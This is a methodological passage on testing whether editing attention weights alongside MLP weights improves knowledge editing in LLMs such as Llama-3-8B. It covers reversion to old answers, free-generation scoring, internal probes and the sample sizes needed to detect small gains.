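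When given a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, Llama-3-8B returned to that answer in 70% of cases after editing with PMET and 53% after editing with MEMIT. The percentages suggest the test used only 91 prompts. A good first step would be to repeat it with the PMET variant that also edits $W_O$, which would show whether the attention edit reduces reversion.

The document test should cover both edited and unedited subjects, since an attention edit could disturb copying in general. The baseline should be an MLP-only edit of equal strength.

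*The Mirage of Model Editing* reports that after 1,000 successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, each of three models answered acceptably for at most 0.2% of the edited facts. Writing all 1,000 facts in one batch with MEMIT raised the score in Llama-3-8B, but it stayed below 30%. A joint edit might deteriorate even sooner because $W_O$ is the smaller matrix, so the researcher should retest early edits as later ones accumulate.

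*CrispEdit* (2026) measures general ability with five standard tests, which cover instruction following, truthfulness, broad knowledge, mathematics and science questions, using 200 examples from each. At a score of 60%, 200 examples give a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not mild damage.

### Scoring answers that the model writes itself

Realistic tests lower the scores of existing editors by far more than the gains that Liu and colleagues report. *The Mirage of Model Editing* introduced QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct their wrong answers, one question at a time. Six methods averaged 38.5% in Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Some methods almost always failed, which lowered the average, but ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

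The study also changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the next table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | ROME's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, answer cut to the right length, token matching | 98.5% | 96.5% | 2.0 |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 2.3 |
| The model generates the answer itself | 85.1% | 78.6% | 6.5 |
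| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 7.9 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 2.7 |

ROME's lead over MEMIT varies by 5.9 points depending on the test, more than IntAttn-Edit's largest reported gain in edit success over MEMIT. Whether a joint edit appears useful could therefore depend on the scoring method.

Letting the model generate until it stops on its own causes the largest drop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. The edit may not cause all of this, since an unedited base model can also keep generating text after it has answered. To measure how much the edit contributes, the researcher could run the same test on facts the model answered correctly before editing.

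Work from 2026 uses this kind of evaluation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) includes free generation among its main measures and notes that, after large weight changes, methods that do well under teacher forcing often do much worse without it. *CrispEdit* lets edited models generate up to 40 tokens and has another model judge the output.

Ye and colleagues use a judge that scores answers from 0 to 5, and they compare its scores with human ratings. One answer that scored 0 began with the new fact, then retracted it and continued from the old one. A test that checked only the first few words would have counted that edit as a success. For a joint edit, the judge should therefore record separately whether the new answer appears, whether the old one appears, and which one the model gives as its final answer.

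### Looking for the old answer inside the model

A model can give the new answer even when the old one is still almost as likely. The score $s$ measures part of this at the output, and three internal checks can add to that measurement.

The simplest test is to project the residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer and record the ranks of the old and new answers, both at the end of the subject's name and at the end of the prompt. Xie and colleagues found that the old answer ranked below the new one at the subject in early layers, even when misleading text later brought the old answer back. A good result at the subject alone therefore doesn't show that the edit will hold.

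A second check uses an intervention from the same study. Xie and colleagues ran an edited model on the ordinary prompt but replaced the last token's vector with the one from a misleading prompt, one layer at a time. In late layers, this made the old answer more probable than the new one. Zeroing selected late attention layers prevented the reversal. If a joint edit corrects the output of those layers, the replacement should no longer reverse the answer, even without zeroing. Using a prompt that repeats "London" for the same replacement would again show whether the change is specific to the old answer.

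Finally, a researcher could train a mask like Holmov and colleagues' for each edit, MLP-only and joint, and compare how often deleting weights from the edited MLP layer brings back the old answer. If this happens less often after the joint edit, the attention edit can suppress the old answer without the full MLP edit. But it could do so by outweighing information in other MLPs, so this test doesn't show where the old fact is stored either.

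### How many facts the experiment needs

Published scores show why sample size matters. With 500 edits to Mistral-7B on zsRE, IntAttn-Edit scored 86.15% and MEMIT 83.58%, a gain of 2.57 points. If we treat these as success rates for 500 independent edits, and the two groups as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8615 \times 0.1385}{500} + \frac{0.8358 \times 0.1642}{500}} \approx 0.0227$$

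or 2.27 points. The gain is only about 1.1 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. The largest gain, 5.65 points on WikiData counterfact, is about 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. But it is also the largest of several comparisons, and the largest of many random differences will often pass that threshold.

IntAttn-Edit consistently beats MEMIT, which is some evidence that its advantage is real. However, the batches of 100, 300 and 500 facts may overlap, and if they do, their results aren't independent confirmations.

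The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because all the facts in a batch are edited into the same weights and can interfere with each other. In a batch of 500, a correlation of 0.002 between any two results would double the variance of the average. But the scores may be more precise than simple success rates. IntAttn-Edit's 92.70% after 100 edits doesn't correspond to a whole number of facts, so the score either gives partial credit for some correct tokens or averages several batches. Either would tend to reduce the standard error.

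A paired comparison is better because both methods edit the same facts. Most facts are easy or hard for both, and these don't help to separate the methods. Let $b$ be the number of facts that only the joint edit gets right and $c$ the number that only the MLP-only edit gets right. With $n$ facts, the gain and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

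If IntAttn-Edit and MEMIT disagreed on 10% of the 500 zsRE facts, the standard error would be 1.41 points instead of 2.27, and the 2.57-point gain would be about 1.8 standard errors. The published averages don't show how often the methods disagree, so readers can't do this calculation for the actual results.

To plan a new experiment, let $q$ be the share of facts on which the methods disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $d$ at the 5% level, the number of facts is roughly

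$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{q - d^2}{d^2}$$

With $q = 0.10$ and $d = 0.02$, this gives about 1,950 facts. An unpaired test comparing success rates of 84% and 86% would need about 5,000 facts in each condition.

| Share of facts on which the methods disagree | Facts needed to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 970 |
| 10% | About 1,950 |
| 20% | About 3,900 |

Cao and colleagues used 120 edits to save computing time. That was plenty to detect the differences of more than 90 points between steering attention and steering MLP outputs. But if two methods disagreed on 10% of edits, a test of this size could reliably detect only gains of about 8 points or more.

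Detecting the interaction takes fewer facts because logits carry more information than yes-or-no results. If $I$ varied between facts with a standard deviation of 3, about 280 facts would be enough to detect an average interaction of 0.5. If edits are made in batches, the researcher should use the same batches in every condition and treat each batch, not each fact, as one observation.

With several behaviours and controls, some comparison will probably look significant by chance, so it is best to name the main comparison in advance. For example, it could be edit success on reworded prompts with freely generated answers.

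### What each result would support

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| The joint edit beats the MLP-only edit but not the scaled-down MLP edit | Smaller MLP updates explain the gain |
| The joint edit beats some MLP-only edits, but not those that do equal damage to other facts | The gain comes from choosing a different edit strength |
| Extra MLP layers do as well as attention layers | Spreading the edit over more layers helps, and attention has no special advantage |
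| Random attention layers do as well as the traced ones | Editing attention can help, but tracing is not a useful way to choose the layers |
| Attention updates from other facts do as well | The attention part is a general correction and doesn't need to contain the new fact |
| The attention-only edit works on the original prompt but not on rewordings | An editor can write to $W_O$, but the new entry is narrow |
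| The joint edit beats every control on rewordings and does no more damage | Changing attention weights improves the edit, wherever the model stored the old fact |
| "Seattle" answers fall under misleading context, but copying of "London" and use of documents don't | The joint edit weakens the old fact specifically |
| "Seattle" and "London" answers fall equally, and the model follows documents less often | The joint edit reduces copying in general |
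| The advantage over all controls is larger for capitals than for equally well-known facts that no head seems to contain | Attention weights may have supplied the old capitals, which fits the evidence from OV matrices |
| The gain appears under teacher forcing but not in free generation | The joint edit improves the test score and not the answers people would see |
| With 1,950 facts and 10% disagreement, the paired difference is close to zero | Any gain in edit success is probably below about 1.5 points, so editing attention needs another justification |
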